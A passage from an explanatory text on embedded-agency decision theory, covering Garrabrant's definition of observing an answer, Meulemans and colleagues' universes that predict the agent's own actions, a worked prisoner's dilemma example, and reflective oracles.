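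He extends the definition to observing the answer to a question, such as the colour of the lamp. The agent's choice must then divide into one part for each answer, such as what to do if the lamp is red and what to do if it is blue. Each part may affect what the agent cares about only in worlds where the lamp is that part's colour. Together the parts form a policy like those of updateless decision theory. When these conditions hold, the agent can choose each part separately, as an agent that updates would.

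To use the definition, someone must specify which feature of the worlds is the agent's choice, and this is part of what a bridge rule would supply. The result also depends on the level of description. If W covered every physical detail, including the agent's stored plan for a red lamp, this plan would differ between the agent's options even when the lamp was blue. The second condition would then fail, and the agent would not count as observing the lamp. The definition also gives no likelihoods, so the four-bit program can't use it to calculate how strongly seeing red supports H2. Garrabrant presents the definition among ideas for future work, some of which he expects to be dead ends.

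### Hypotheses that predict the agent's own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe another way to put the agent inside its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which predicts both the agent's actions and what it will perceive, whereas AIXI's hypotheses predict only what it will perceive. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself, and its actions can be evidence about everything else.

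This matters most when other agents resemble it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, the other player always acts as the agent does. In the second, the other player cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. In both, the agent has an even chance of cooperating.

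If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 3/4, and the agent expects 2.25 points. If the agent defects, that probability is only 1/4 and it expects 2 points, so it cooperates. An agent that didn't treat its own action as evidence would put the probability at 1/2 whichever action it took, and would defect. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a prior that favours short programs makes such links between agents likely, because a universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

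The agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and no computable universe can contain an uncomputable ideal agent like AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. With a reflective oracle, the agent can consider all computable universes as well as universes that contain agents like itself.

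These hypotheses, like AIXI's, need no bridge rule because they are already expressed in terms of the agent's inputs and outputs. Predicting its own actions could still help the agent with a problem that AIXI has, since a universe can include the possibility that the agent will choose badly after its memory is damaged. But a universe can predict every action and percept correctly without identifying the computer that produces them, so an agent that wanted to protect that computer would have to find it among the other objects in the world.
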